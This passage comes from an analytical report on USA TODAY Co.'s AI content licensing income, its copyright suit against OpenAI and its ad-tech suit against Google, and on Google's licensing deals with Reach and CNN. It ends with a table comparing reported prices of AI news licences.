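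The increase from 2025 gives a better guess. If the older businesses earned the same in 2026 as in 2025, the new AI deals brought in about $26 million over nine months, less than 2% of the company's revenue. Total AI income would be higher, because the 2025 figures already include some AI money from Copilot Daily and, from the summer, Perplexity. But the new deals brought in less if affiliate and syndication income also grew. The upper limit applies to revenue in the accounts, not to cash. A buyer may have paid in advance for articles that the newspapers haven't written yet, and the company would book that money later.

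Even so, licensing matters more to profit than to revenue, because the newspapers have already paid to write the articles. Adjusted EBITDA, a measure of operating profit that excludes interest, tax, depreciation and some one-off costs, rose by $22.6 million in the first quarter, from $50.5 million to $73.1 million. Digital other revenue rose by $18.8 million in the same quarter. The company had also been cutting costs, so outsiders can't tell exactly how much of the profit increase came from licensing, but it could account for most of it.

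### Why the income is "lumpy"

Reed told investors in April that AI licensing was "a little bit lumpy or unpredictable" in the near term. MarketBeat had reported a similar warning in February. Trisha Gosser, the chief financial officer, said to expect less from licensing in the second quarter. Digital other revenue did fall, by about 40%, between the first quarter and the second.

One cause is that there are few buyers. When a company has only four AI customers, each contract noticeably affects its revenue, unlike a single cancellation among 1.5 million digital subscribers. When management announced the Microsoft marketplace deal, it expected the new licensing to help the following quarter, according to PPC Land's *Gannett reports third quarter results announces Microsoft AI licensing deal* (2025). A year later, the company cut its 2026 revenue forecast, and Gosser gave the timing of expected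 AI deals as one reason, according to Griffin.

Accounting rules probably add to the swings. Under American rules, a company generally books revenue from licensing existing material as soon as the customer can start using it, even if the customer pays in instalments. It gradually books revenue from a continuing supply of new articles, and it books usage-based payments as the use happens.

In a hypothetical contract, an AI company agrees to pay a publisher $36 million over three years, starting in January: $12 million for an archive, which the publisher hands over immediately, and $24 million for new articles. The publisher books $14 million in the first quarter, made up of the full $12 million for the archive and $2 million for new articles. It books $2 million in each later quarter. An investor who saw only the totals might think the customer had left when revenue fell from $14 million to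 $2 million, even though both sides were following the contract.

USA TODAY Co.'s figures follow a similar pattern, with an increase of $18.8 million followed by increases of $3.4 million and $4.2 million, so the first quarter may have included a one-off payment for archive content. Meta would be the most likely payer, since its deal was new, covered archives and was one of the two that Reed credited for the quarter. But a signing fee would produce the same pattern, and the sources don't show which it was.

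If the first quarter was exceptional, the second and third are a better guide to steady income. Based on those two quarters, the AI deals seem to add about $3 million to $4 million a quarter to what the line earned a year before, or around $15 million a year. The Apple deal will appear only in later results.

### Did AI earn more than advertising?

USA TODAY Co. earned more from advertising than from AI in the first quarter, contrary to a trade headline published after the results. USA TODAY Co. (2026) reported $80.9 million in digital advertising revenue, excluding print advertising. That was about 2.4 times all digital other revenue, which includes AI licensing, even though it was licensing's best quarter. In the second quarter, the American newspapers and Newsquest together sold $79.8 million of digital advertising, nearly four times digital other revenue.

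AI licensing probably contributed more to the company's growth than advertising did. In the first quarter, digital other revenue grew by $18.8 million, while digital advertising fell by 3%, or about $2.5 million. Because advertising shrank, any increase in licensing revenue would have contributed more to growth.

By the third quarter, licensing was no longer growing fast enough to offset falling revenue elsewhere. According to Griffin's account of the earnings call, Reed said that indirect advertising, which automated exchanges and recommendation companies place on a site, had fallen 32%. It now brings in about $100 million a year, or $25 million a quarter, so the company must have lost roughly $12 million compared with the same quarter of 2025. Digital other revenue, which includes licensing, syndication and affiliate revenue, grew by $4.2 million, about a third of that loss.

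Reed blamed the fall in advertising revenue on changes in how people search, which include AI-written answers. Gosser also pointed to the loss of an advertising partner and to a Google policy against spam. To the extent that AI answers are the cause, the company is losing more advertising revenue to AI than it currently earns from AI licences.

### Can a publisher sell its archive only once?

Digiday reported that Reed expects real-time content to become more valuable than the archive, because an archive can be used only once to train a large language model.

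The theory is right about any single model. Once Meta has trained a model on the Tennessean's back issues, it doesn't need them again for that model. But the publisher may still be able to sell them to Meta for later models, or to other buyers.

After giving Meta a copy of its archive, USA TODAY Co. can still sell copies to Microsoft, Apple or anyone else, unless it has promised somebody exclusivity. No announcement mentions such a promise, and Apple's deal for "past" reporting came a year after Meta's deal for archival content. But perhaps only a dozen companies in the world train large models from scratch and have the money to pay for text, and some of them believe they already have the articles and the legal right to use them.

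Each buyer also trains more than one model. Developers usually train a major new model from scratch, so old text is useful again each time, as WebText was for GPT-3. Archives are therefore needed repeatedly, as news is, but the buyer already has a copy of the archive. It will pay again only if the contract requires it to, for instance by covering only one model, or by ending after three years and requiring the buyer to delete its copy.

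Such clauses are hard to police because a publisher can't inspect a new model to see whether its articles were used in training. Reed's "once" may realistically describe the contracts a newspaper group can get and enforce, but the technology doesn't impose that limit.

Reed gave investors another reason to expect more than one sale. The company is digitising parts of its archive that have never been available for training, and he sees them as a further source of revenue. This material may be the strongest part of the company's offer. Even if courts decide that training on public web pages is fair use, a crawler can't download a 1974 edition of the Courier Journal that exists only on microfilm, so an AI company would have to get it from whoever holds the film.

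Real-time content has weaknesses too. Copyright doesn't protect facts, so an AI company that won't pay the Indianapolis Star for a story about the governor can usually get the same facts from the Associated Press or a local television station. USA TODAY Co.'s best real-time product is news that nobody else has, such as a water board's vote in a small town. But few people ask a chatbot about any one water board, and under a usage-based deal an article that nobody asks about earns nothing. The 200 local newspapers would have to cover enough different subjects to make up for the small audience for each story.

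The figures so far are only mild evidence for Reed's view. Digital other revenue grew by about 4% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, which could reflect slowly rising payments for new articles or a good few weeks for affiliate links. In November Reed told investors that he expected one or two more AI deals by the end of the year, and that deals across the industry had slowed. Apple is presumably one of the deals he expected. Reed also had a reason to stress the real-time half of the business, because investors pay more for shares in a company whose income recurs every quarter than for one that relies on single sales.

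### Getting the content ready to sell

According to PPC Land, the company prepared by producing a large amount of original material every day, digitising its archive, and blocking software that tries to take content without permission. The company has since also started changing the format of its web pages so that AI systems can read them more easily.

To digitise an old newspaper, somebody has to photograph each page or scan the microfilm. Software then turns the image into text, and makes many mistakes where the ink has faded. Next it has to work out which columns belong to which article, since a front-page story may continue on page 12 next to an advert. Otherwise, a model would train on sentences that switch partway through from a news story to an advert.

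The rights to old newspapers are also more complicated than the rights to a website. Copyright has expired on everything American newspapers published before 1931, and on many issues from then until 1963 because their owners never filed the required renewal. USA TODAY Co. can charge for access to clean files of those issues, but it has no copyright to license. For later decades, it may lack the rights to some freelance articles. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that The New York Times and other publishers had infringed freelancers' copyrights by putting their articles into electronic databases without permission.

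The work on current pages is at an earlier stage. *USA Today Co. is reformatting content to attract more AI licensing deals* (Guaglione, August 2026) reported that the company was testing several approaches. One was to offer pages in markdown, a plain text format that marks headings and links with a few simple symbols. An ordinary news page contains far more code for menus, adverts and tracking than journalism, and a markdown version saves the AI system from having to extract the article. Kara Chiles, who runs product management at the company, said most of the changes were to metadata and templates and that human readers probably wouldn't notice them.

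The company is also recording which bots visit its pages, how many readers AI products send back, and which articles Google cites in its AI-written search summaries. A record of this kind could help in a negotiation. If an AI company's software has asked for Milwaukee Journal Sentinel articles two million times in a month, the company can hardly claim to have no interest in Milwaukee. (The figure is invented.)

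Guaglione explains that publishers who learn how to appear in AI answers also hope to sell that knowledge to advertisers. Griffin says USA TODAY Co. is working on branded content (articles that an advertiser pays for) designed for AI tools to find. A buyer of trusted journalism might want to know how carefully the company separates its journalism from branded content.

Making pages easy for machines to read can also undermine efforts to keep machines out, because a clean markdown page is as convenient for a company that doesn't pay as for one that does. The obvious solution is to show the page only to customers, but that works only if the publisher can block other companies' bots.

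Websites have two main ways to block a crawler. They can list the crawlers that should stay away in a file called robots.txt, but a crawler's owner can ignore it. Or their servers can check each visitor's name and network address and refuse to send the page. The second method works against bots that identify themselves accurately, but less well against those disguised as a person using an ordinary browser. Neither method removes copies that already exist, such as those in Common Crawl, or stops a crawler from copying the same article from a site that has republished it.

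On the October 2025 earnings call, Reed said the company had blocked 75 million AI bots in September alone, about 70 million of them from OpenAI. These must be individual page requests, not separate programs, and some were probably for retrieval rather than for collecting training data. Still, a year before the lawsuit, the company was blocking more than two million requests a day from OpenAI's software.

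## Why sue OpenAI while licensing to its rivals?

USA TODAY Co. says it sued because OpenAI used its journalism without permission or payment. Almost any publisher suing an AI company could say the same. That reason doesn't explain why the company chose OpenAI, left out Microsoft, or sued in October 2026, and outsiders mostly have to infer why.

Mike Reed's reported remarks about AI on the November 2026 earnings call concerned selling licences. He was more revealing in August, when, according to PPC Land (2026), he described AI platforms as a second audience alongside human readers and said far more crawlers and scrapers were seeking the same material without agreements. In that account, AI companies with contracts are customers, and the problem is the companies without them.

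Published accounts of the suit mention no talks between USA TODAY Co. and OpenAI. In an earlier case, The New York Times sued after licensing negotiations broke down, as Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI says it was negotiating in good faith and learned of that lawsuit by reading the newspaper. In another earlier case, dictionary publishers allege that they approached OpenAI about a licence in November 2024 and that it rebuffed them, according to Fortune (2026).

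USA TODAY Co. and OpenAI may well have talked in private. Whether OpenAI made an offer matters, because a publisher that turned down a low offer has more bargaining power than one that never got an offer.

### Why OpenAI?

OpenAI sent most of the bot requests that USA TODAY Co. said it blocked in September 2025, which supports the company's stated reason for suing. OpenAI also pays other publishers. It lists more than 20 publications as partners, including The Atlantic, Hearst, News Corp and Vox Media. USA TODAY Co., which has more than 200 local newspapers, could reasonably ask why it isn't among them.

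But non-payment can't be the whole explanation, because Google also seemed to be using the group's journalism in AI answers without a licence. In August Reed said he hoped to negotiate a "fair licensing deal" with Google that would cover ordinary search results and AI summaries. If Google refused, USA TODAY Co. would block its crawler, perhaps within nine to 15 months, but he didn't threaten a copyright suit.

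One likely difference is that Google still sends the newspapers a lot of readers. The USA TODAY Network's coverage of the 2026 World Cup drew 97 million page views, nearly 65% of them from search. USA TODAY Co. therefore has something to lose by fighting Google over AI, and it also has a threat against Google that it hasn't used yet. With OpenAI, it had already blocked the company's crawlers for at least a year without getting a licence, so a lawsuit was the obvious next step. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the order of events.

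Blocking also doesn't affect articles that OpenAI has already used for training. A publisher can't sell an archive for much to a company that already has a copy, unless the copy is illegal or incomplete. It can sell a release, which is a promise not to sue over past copying, but OpenAI has little reason to pay for one unless it thinks it might lose in court. No source says that USA TODAY Co. sued so that it could sell a release, but the suit makes a release more valuable.

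The company may also be suing to protect the prices its licensees pay. If Meta's licence came up for renewal, for example, Meta's negotiator could point out that OpenAI trained on the same newspapers for nothing. The publisher would be better placed if it could reply that it is suing OpenAI. The evidence for this motive is thin, however. Reed told investors that AI deals had slowed across the industry, but that could be because buyers are waiting for the courts to rule on fair use, or because they have all the news they need. The company's existing licences also seem to be mainly for retrieval, and free training undercuts the price of retrieval only indirectly.

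OpenAI may have been the easiest AI company to sue. It had published a list of the websites in its early training data, and other newspapers had spent years obtaining its internal documents. *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reported on 21 September that newly unsealed material from The New York Times's case could encourage more lawsuits and help publishers in licensing talks. USA TODAY Co. sued 17 days later. The unsealed material may have encouraged it, but lawyers rarely write a 79-page complaint from scratch that quickly, and The Seattle Times and Newsday had already sued on 4 September.

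### Why not Microsoft?

Newspapers that sue OpenAI often sue Microsoft too. In *Seattle Times v. OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that both companies built enormously lucrative businesses by copying journalism. Richner Communications and its fellow publishers are suing Microsoft along with ten OpenAI entities. USA TODAY Co. did not name Microsoft as a defendant, although its lawyers had sued Microsoft for the Alden newspapers and, as PayAuthors noted, cite a Microsoft executive in the new complaint.

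The most likely explanation is that Microsoft buys USA TODAY Co.'s news for Copilot. Its agreement was one of the two behind the jump in licensing revenue in early 2026. No source gives this as the reason, and the business relationship could have had its effect in two different ways.

USA TODAY Co. may have chosen not to sue Microsoft because Microsoft is a good customer, in which case it could still sue later. Or their contract may release Microsoft from claims over past copying. Part of what Microsoft pays would then in effect be compensation for that copying. This would be important evidence that publishers can get paid for training, but the contract is private.

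Leaving Microsoft out of the lawsuit probably doesn't hurt the publishers much. When two companies are jointly liable for infringing the same work, the owner gets one award of statutory damages and can collect all of it from either company. OpenAI can afford $250 million. The publishers can also demand relevant documents from Microsoft without suing it. If the publishers won, Microsoft would still bear some of the loss as a major shareholder in OpenAI.

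### Can the company afford a long fight?

USA TODAY Co. was cutting jobs when it sued OpenAI. The $100 million cost programme began in late September and early October, according to Griffin. Quartr's *USA TODAY (TDAY) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2026) reports that the company had completed an earlier $100 million programme by the third quarter of 2025.

In the third quarter of 2026, which ended eight days before the suit, USA TODAY Co.'s revenue fell 7.4% and its operating profit (adjusted EBITDA) fell 36% to $36.6 million. The net loss of $4.6 million was smaller than the $39.2 million loss a year earlier, as Editor and Publisher reported, but the company had made a profit of $9.1 million in the second quarter. Reed blamed changes in how people search, as well as inflation.

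The newspapers have also been losing readers online. The group's average monthly unique visitors fell about 14%, from 187 million in the third quarter of 2025 to 161 million a year later. Most of the drop came in the spring of 2026, when the average fell from 180 million to 158 million in a single quarter before recovering slightly.

Debt is probably a bigger constraint than the quarterly loss. At the end of September the company owed $952.9 million and had $68.2 million in cash. Its free cash flow for the quarter, the cash left after running the business and investing in it, was $4.3 million. A copyright case that goes to trial can cost many millions, which would be a significant expense if the company is paying its legal bills as they come in, but its fee arrangement with its lawyers isn't public.

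All this gives the company a reason to prefer money soon. Suppose OpenAI offered $50 million today, an invented figure. The company pays an effective rate of about 8.9% on its main term loan, so repaying $50 million of that debt now is worth as much as receiving roughly $65 million in three years. It should reject the offer only if it expects to receive more than that after legal costs, allowing for the chance of getting nothing. A richer publisher with no debt could hold out for longer.

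Still, the company isn't acting as though it were desperate for cash. Management plans to buy back shares, which it considers undervalued, and a company worried about its next legal bill wouldn't normally do that. In November the company also arranged to borrow up to $50 million more from funds managed by Apollo, an investment firm, and it may use that money for buybacks, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *USA TODAY (TDAY) Q3 2026* (2026).

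Waiting may also cost USA TODAY Co. fairly little, because other publishers have already paid for much of the work in the consolidated OpenAI litigation, including the dispute over documents and the arguments about fair use. It can let them get a ruling before deciding what to do. Its finances probably make it more willing than The New York Times to settle for a decent licence, but they don't force it to accept a bad one. Its long lawsuit against Google is better evidence than its finances of how stubborn it can be.

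### The advertising suit against Google

On 20 June 2023 the company sued Google for monopolising the technology that websites use to sell advertising. The case is not about AI or copyright.

When a reader opens an article, software called an ad server offers the page's advertising space to an exchange. The exchange runs a split-second auction among advertisers, and the winner's advert appears. Google owns both a widely used ad server and a leading exchange, AdX. The publishers say Google used its control of these tools to charge excessive fees and reduce publishers' advertising revenue.

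In a hypothetical example, an advertiser pays $10 to show an advert a thousand times. Google's exchange keeps $2 and the newspaper gets $8. If real competition would have cut the exchange's share to $1, the lack of it cost the newspaper $1. A large newspaper group sells billions of adverts over the years, so these small losses can add up to a very large claim.

USA TODAY Co.'s case against Google has gone well so far. In a separate case brought by the US government and several states, a federal court in Virginia found that Google had illegally monopolised two advertising technology markets. In October 2025 the New York judge, Kevin Castel, granted a partial ruling that Reed said "establishes liability on several claims", PPC Land reported. On 30 September 2026, eight days before the company sued OpenAI, Castel cleared the way for a jury trial on damages related to AdX.

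USA TODAY Co. can seek about $900 million in damages from Google, the Daily Mail's owner about $600 million, and a class of some 5,000 other publishers about $1.7 billion, according to Claims Journal's *Google Faces $3.2 Billion Damage Claims on Ad-Tech Monopoly* (2026). Google prevailed on some claims, according to Editor & Publisher's *Publishers clear major hurdle in Google ad-tech antitrust fight* (2026), and says it will defend itself against the rest in court.

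The trial is due to start on 5 April 2027. The company calculates its damages at $901 million through 2024 and plans to add later losses before the trial. American competition law triples proven damages, so the full claim is already about $2.7 billion, three times the company's market value.

Investors evidently don't expect USA TODAY Co. to collect anywhere near the tripled damages from its Google claim. The company's market value is about $890 million, so even if investors thought the newspapers were worth only enough to cover their debts, they would be valuing the claim at no more than a third of the tripled damages. They may be allowing for appeals, taxes, legal fees, a smaller jury award or a settlement.

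Management nevertheless treats the claim like a valuable asset, updating investors on the case alongside revenue and licensing deals. After September's ruling, Polly Grunfeld Sack, the chief legal counsel, put worldwide damages at $1 billion before tripling and spoke of the company's "path to recovery". Under accounting rules, however, the claim is a gain contingency, so the company can't record any winnings until the case is resolved.

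Litigation has already helped USA TODAY Co.'s results, though. In the second quarter of 2026, Google litigation costs and other legal settlements contributed $11.3 million of income, more than the company's net profit for the quarter. The amount included reimbursements, but PPC Land doesn't say who paid them. If an outside party is sharing the cost of the Google case, the company could perhaps make a similar arrangement for the OpenAI case, but there is no evidence that it has.

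The Google case suggests that USA TODAY Co. is willing to pursue a technology company for years and take it to a jury. It also shows that the company will still do business with a firm it is suing, since Reed was hoping for an AI licence from Google during the $901 million lawsuit. So he would probably sign one with OpenAI too, at the right price.

The analogy doesn't extend to the company's chances of winning, because the two claims are legally very different.

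| | Suit against Google | Suit against OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged wrong | Abusing monopoly power over advertising technology | Copying articles without permission |
| What the publisher must show | Harm to competition that cost it money | Valid copyrights and copying of protected wording |
| Main issue still open | How much the publisher lost | Whether fair use covers training |
| Damages | Proven losses, tripled | Losses plus OpenAI's profits, or a sum per work within fixed limits |
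| Stage | Jury trial due in April 2027 | Complaint filed in October 2026 |

The publishers suing Google had help from the US government, which proved the central facts in its own case against the company. The newspapers suing OpenAI have had no such help. Google's fees are also much easier to measure than an article's contribution to a language model, because advertising systems log every sale. A win against Google would not set a price for training data, because the jury would be deciding what advertising should have cost.

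The Google case could still affect the OpenAI case by changing USA TODAY Co.'s finances. A large payment from Google would let the company reduce its debt and wait for a better offer from OpenAI. Losing the April trial would make an early settlement with OpenAI more attractive.

### Is it inconsistent to sell to some AI companies and sue another?

USA TODAY Co. can sue OpenAI while taking money from several other AI companies without being hypocritical, at least in any simple sense, because it objects to unpaid use. It doesn't claim to oppose AI, and it puts an AI answer engine on its own pages and is reformatting its articles so that machines can read them.

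OpenAI could also be accused of inconsistency, because it pays publishers while maintaining that the law lets it train on public articles for free. Its position is consistent if the payments are for other things, such as current news, convenient access or cooperation on products. OpenAI describes the partnerships as a way to reach new audiences and build new products.

A stronger criticism of USA TODAY Co. is that its licensing deals could do the same harm it accuses OpenAI of doing. The company alleges that OpenAI trained its models to summarise articles instead of linking to them, which keeps readers away from the company's newspapers. Meta AI, Perplexity and Siri AI also answer questions using the company's journalism, with its permission. If someone in Indianapolis gets the whole story from Siri, the Indianapolis Star loses the visit, as it would if she had asked ChatGPT. The licensed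 products are meant to include links, but a reader who already has her answer may not follow one.

The company can reply that its licensees pay for lost visits and OpenAI doesn't. That is a good answer if the payments are large enough. But in giving it, the company also admits that money can make up for the harm, which is hard to reconcile with its request that a court destroy OpenAI's models.

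## What did Reach and CNN agree with Google, and does it pay for training?

In October 2026 Reach and CNN both sold Google what the companies call "enhanced content rights", and neither publisher has explained what those rights include. They might only let Google show summaries of articles in Google News, or they might also let it train its models on everything the publisher has ever posted, which is the use USA TODAY Co. is suing OpenAI over. Reports about Google's offers to other publishers suggest that at least the Reach deal probably includes training, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the money pays for that.

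### What the companies announced

Under a multiyear agreement, Google will pay CNN for rights "enabling experimental features in Google products". Sam Felix, a senior vice president at the network, described CNN as "compensated for the delivery and use of our unique intellectual property". "Use" could include training, but CNN didn't say whether the deal covers training rights or name the Google products involved, according to *CNN Strikes Multiyear AI Content Deal With Google* (Katz, 2026).

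Reach disclosed even less. Its deal covers news from its British and Irish titles, but Abu-Fadel found no contract length, no list of titles, and no indication of whether Google pays a fixed fee or by use. The companies didn't promise a public release of the experimental features. Piers North, Reach's chief executive, mentioned the archives as well as local and real-time reporting when he explained what Reach has to offer. He was describing what Reach owns, which isn't necessarily what Google bought, so his mention of the archives is only weak evidence that the deal covers training.

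| | Reach | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| News of the deal | 13 October 2026 | 15 October 2026 |
| Content | News from its UK and Irish titles | CNN's journalism, extent undisclosed |
| Product | Experimental AI features, not named | Experimental AI features, not named |
| Payment | Yes, amount and method undisclosed | Yes, amount and method undisclosed |
| Duration | Undisclosed | Multi-year |
| Training | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

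In one report, *Google signs AI licensing partnership with CNN*, Keys (2026) wrote that CNN will be paid for giving Google access to content "to train AI programs and features". This is weak evidence that the deal covers training, because CNN itself refers to enabling features, and people often say "train" for anything an AI company does with an article.

The features Google says it is testing with publishers include article overviews on their Google News pages and audio briefings that listeners can customise, according to *CNN signs AI partnership with Google to license its content* (Sicurella, 2026). If the Liverpool Echo, a Reach paper, published a story about a hospital closing its maternity ward, Google's model would take in the text, write a short overview and show it on the Echo's Google News page with a link to the story. This works like retrieval, so Google could run both features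 without training on any Reach articles.

### From News Showcase to 400 publications

Google was paying publishers well before it had a chatbot. In October 2020 it launched News Showcase, which pays publishers for stories they choose and present in Google News with timelines, bullet points and related articles. Google set aside $1 billion for the first three years, and nearly 200 publications had signed up at the launch, according to Fortune (2020). France and Australia were then pressing Google to pay for news, and Showcase let it pay publishers without conceding that it owed them anything for showing their links in ordinary search.

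In January 2025, the Associated Press agreed to supply a feed of current news for Gemini, Google's chatbot. MediaPost's *Google Gets Newsy With AP* describes the deal as Google's first with a news organisation for AI. The Australian news agency AAP made a similar agreement that August (AAP, 2025). Both deals covered real-time content to help Gemini answer questions about the news.

Bloomberg Law's *Google in Licensing Talks With News Groups, Following AI Rivals* (2025) reported in July that Google also wanted about 20 national news outlets for a pilot project. The pilot began in December 2025 with The Guardian, The Washington Post, Der Spiegel, El País, The Times of India and others.

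Google launched the pilot in a post, *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships*, which described it as an addition to Google's existing commercial partnerships with more than 3,000 publications and other content providers. Google said it pays these partners for "extended display rights", which concern how much of an article it may show people. It also pays for delivery methods such as APIs, which let its computers collect articles directly from a publisher's system. Google didn't describe the pilot as licensing, and nothing in the post suggested that it was asking publishers to sell training data.

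The Financial Times joined in February 2026. Even then, Roush (2026) could report only that Google's new deals "are believed to involve cash payments" (*FT signs AI deal with Google*).

By October the pilot had grown from the planned 20 outlets to more than 400 publications. But that number may overstate how many companies have signed, because Reach alone owns more than 100 news brands. If Google counts each brand, the Reach contract could account for a quarter of the total.

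### Does Google's money pay for training?

The strongest evidence that it pays for training is reporting on the contracts Google offered between the launch and October. In June 2026 the technology news site The Information reported, citing one unnamed source, that Google was asking publishers in the pilot for broad rights over how it uses their content. PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* described the choice as sharing content for training or losing the fees. MediaPost's *Google Looks To Reportedly Broaden Publisher Licensing Deals* (2026) also listed training among the uses the broader permissions would allow.

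In August, *The prisoner's dilemma* (Ponsford, 2026) reported that Google was offering most major British news publishers confidential deals that covered training, grounding (retrieval) and AI Mode, the chatbot-style version of Google Search. Reach is one of the largest of those publishers, and its deal became public ten weeks later, so it probably covers training too.

Google's public wording changed over the same period, from "extended display rights" in December to "enhanced content rights" in October. The new phrase is broad enough to include training, but press officers change wording for many reasons, and this change would mean little without the reports from June and August.

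CNN's contract is harder to guess at. The June report concerned publishers in the pilot generally, but it relied on one source, and a network of CNN's size might have been able to keep training out of the deal or charge more for it. But CNN didn't say that it hadn't sold training rights, even though it had an obvious chance to and saying so would have helped it negotiate with other AI companies.

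Even if both contracts allow training, they may not set a separate price for it. In a hypothetical contract, Google pays a publisher £5 million a year for article overviews, audio briefings, use in AI Mode and training. To work out what the training permission is worth, an outsider would need to know what Google would pay without it. If Google really does refuse to pay any fee unless the publisher allows training, there is no offer without training to compare.

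Google may insist on permission to train because it values training on news very highly, or just as easily because the permission costs nothing extra when it is already paying for the rest, and protects it from a lawsuit like the one against OpenAI.

Google is also testing payments that are clearly tied to AI-written answers. It has paid roughly 100 digital publishers based on how much their content contributes to these answers in search and other products, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*. Neither Reach nor CNN has said that its deal works this way.

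### Why Google is harder to refuse than OpenAI

A publisher loses little by blocking OpenAI's training crawler, because that crawler doesn't bring it readers. Google's crawler does, because it collects pages for the search index. Google has also used that index to write AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above the ordinary search results.

When AI Overviews launched in 2024, Google already had a setting that let publishers keep their articles out of training for Gemini, but it didn't apply to AI Overviews. A publisher could stay out of those by blocking Google's crawler, but its pages would eventually disappear from search. It could instead forbid Google to show any extract from its pages, but then its ordinary search results would also lose the preview text that helps attract clicks. Publishers complained that in practice they had to accept the summaries or give up their visibility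 in search.

Sicurella reports that media companies have lost between 20% and nearly half of their web traffic to AI-powered search tools over a year and a half. At Reach, fewer visits from Google led to a 40% drop in page views on its own sites in the first half of 2026, according to the Aberdeen & Grampian Chamber of Commerce. Reach's digital revenue fell by about £7 million (11.4%) from a year earlier, to £54.2 million. If the decline continued at that rate, Google would have to pay Reach around £14 million a year to make up for it, although Google isn't responsible for all of it.

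North has told investors that Reach assumes its Google traffic is "unlikely to recover" (VideoWeek, 2026). This makes Google's money more attractive to Reach but weakens Google's main threat, since a publisher that expects to lose the traffic has less reason to protect it. By contrast, Neil Vogel, who runs the American magazine publisher People Inc, said in August that what his company gets from Google is still worth having (Tobitt, 2026, *People Inc not blocking Google 'at the moment'*).

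### Penske's lawsuit and the British opt-out

Penske Media, the owner of Rolling Stone and Variety, sued Google in September 2025 to break the link between search and AI summaries. It filed in the federal court in Washington that had ruled a year earlier that Google illegally monopolised search. Penske argues that Google uses its power over search to make publishers supply material for AI Overviews, which then keep readers away from their sites. This is a competition claim, so Penske doesn't need to show that a summary infringes copyright. Google says AI Overviews make search more useful and send visitors to a wider range of sites. Newtalk's *Google推AI新聞計畫 CNN等400多家媒體授權內容* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the CNN deal, mentioned Penske's suit in October 2026 but gave no outcome.

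British publishers got further through a regulator. On 3 June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority decided that Google must let news publishers opt out of AI Overviews and of having their material used to train or fine-tune its models. According to the British Copyright Council, Google must also credit publishers whose material it uses with a link that is easy to see, and give them data on how people engage with their material in AI features. When the rules were still proposals, a Google executive said the company was exploring "more granular controls" and called the work a "huge engineering project", Press Gazette reported.

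The regulator's decision may have influenced the Reach deal. Within two months of it, Google was offering British publishers money for contracts that included training. The opt-out doesn't entitle publishers to payment, but it gives them bargaining power because Google now needs them not to use it. No source gives this as Google's reason for the offers, and Google was asking for broad rights in other countries too. In June, it also accepted that publishers needed a "new value exchange" (Brooker, 2026, *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers*).

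British publishers still find it hard to use the opt-out because each fears doing so alone. An adviser to major publishers told Ponsford that if a publisher opts out while a competitor signs with Google, the competitor gets both the cash and what little traffic remains. Ponsford's article compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each choose what is best for themselves both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

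In an example with invented figures, two rival publishers each get £10 million if both opt out, because Google has to improve its offer. If only one signs, it gets £12 million and the other gets £5 million. If both sign, each gets £7 million. Each publisher therefore gets £2 million more by signing, whatever its rival does. So both sign, and each ends up with £3 million less than if both had opted out.

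This argument's weak point is its assumption that Google would pay more if everyone refused. Google could turn to news agencies, broadcasters and foreign newspapers instead, and most readers might not notice. In that case, publishers who sign are taking the best offer they will get, not falling into a trap. Publishers who agreed to withhold their articles could also run into competition law. According to Ponsford, most publishers say at industry events that they should bargain with Google together, but many privately sign on their own.

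### Amazon, Meta and Perplexity

Reach's only AI deal before it signed with Google was with Amazon. Amazon pays Reach each time its voice assistant Alexa or its Nova model uses Reach's content, according to Press Gazette. Payment per use suits retrieval better than training, and Reach bears the risk that few people will ask Alexa about the news.

North said at the time that Reach had also had good conversations with Google and Meta, that other companies were less receptive, and that Reach was prepared for both "courtship and courts". The Google deal therefore does not indicate that Reach has ruled out suing other companies.

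In December 2025, Meta named CNN and USA TODAY among the news organisations whose reporting its chatbot would use to answer questions. In May 2026, CNN sued Perplexity, alleging that the company copied and repackaged its work to power an AI search engine without permission or payment. Perplexity's product does much the same thing as Meta's. As far as the allegations show, CNN objects to Perplexity using its articles without permission or payment, not to a chatbot answering questions with them. USA TODAY Co., by contrast, licensed its articles to Perplexity.

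### How the Google deals differ from the suit against OpenAI

USA TODAY Co. wants damages for copying that it says OpenAI has already done, while CNN and Reach are being paid for what Google may do from now on. Google has probably already trained on their public articles, and the contracts may release it from claims over that training, as Microsoft's contract with USA TODAY Co. may do. Neither CNN nor Reach has mentioned such a release.

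Google could also offer CNN and Reach more than cash, because its deals include features meant to bring them more readers. OpenAI is less able to bring readers to a newspaper.

CNN and Reach accepted an offer from Google, but USA TODAY Co. isn't known to have received one from OpenAI, so its lawsuit can't be read as a refusal of similar terms. The Brazilian newspaper Folha is a better example of how a publisher can combine dealing with AI companies and suing them. It joined Google's pilot while suing OpenAI, and later settled the lawsuit by signing with OpenAI too. If Google offered USA TODAY Co. the same terms as CNN, USA TODAY Co. could also accept them and keep suing OpenAI.

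## What do AI companies pay for news, and how does $250 million compare?

USA TODAY Co.'s demand for $250 million is high compared with what AI companies pay for news licences. Spread over five years, it comes to $50 million a year, which is about what News Corp reportedly gets from OpenAI and at least twice what The New York Times reportedly gets from Amazon. But nine regional newspaper publishers have asked the same court for more than $10 billion from OpenAI.

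### The known prices

In this table, "disclosed" means a party to the deal published the figure. "Reported" means journalists got it from unnamed people or a private document, and "estimated" means an outsider calculated or guessed it.

| Deal | Price | Status | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's offers to publishers, early 2024 | $1 million to $5 million a year | Reported | Training on articles |
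| Dotdash Meredith and OpenAI, 2024 | About $16 million a year, plus a usage-based payment | Estimated from its parent company's accounts | Magazine content, including for ChatGPT's answers |
| News Corp and OpenAI, May 2024 | More than $250 million over five years, partly in credits | Reported | Training and retrieval, with new and archived articles |
| New York Times and Amazon, May 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year | Reported | Training, plus summaries and excerpts in products such as Alexa |
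| Perplexity's pool for publishers, October 2025 | $42.5 million, shared | Disclosed | Use of articles in Perplexity's products |
| News Corp and Meta, March 2026 | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years | Reported | Retrieval of new articles and training on archives |
| Two Indian newspaper groups and OpenAI, 2026 | About $5 million and $3 million a year | Estimated | Undisclosed |
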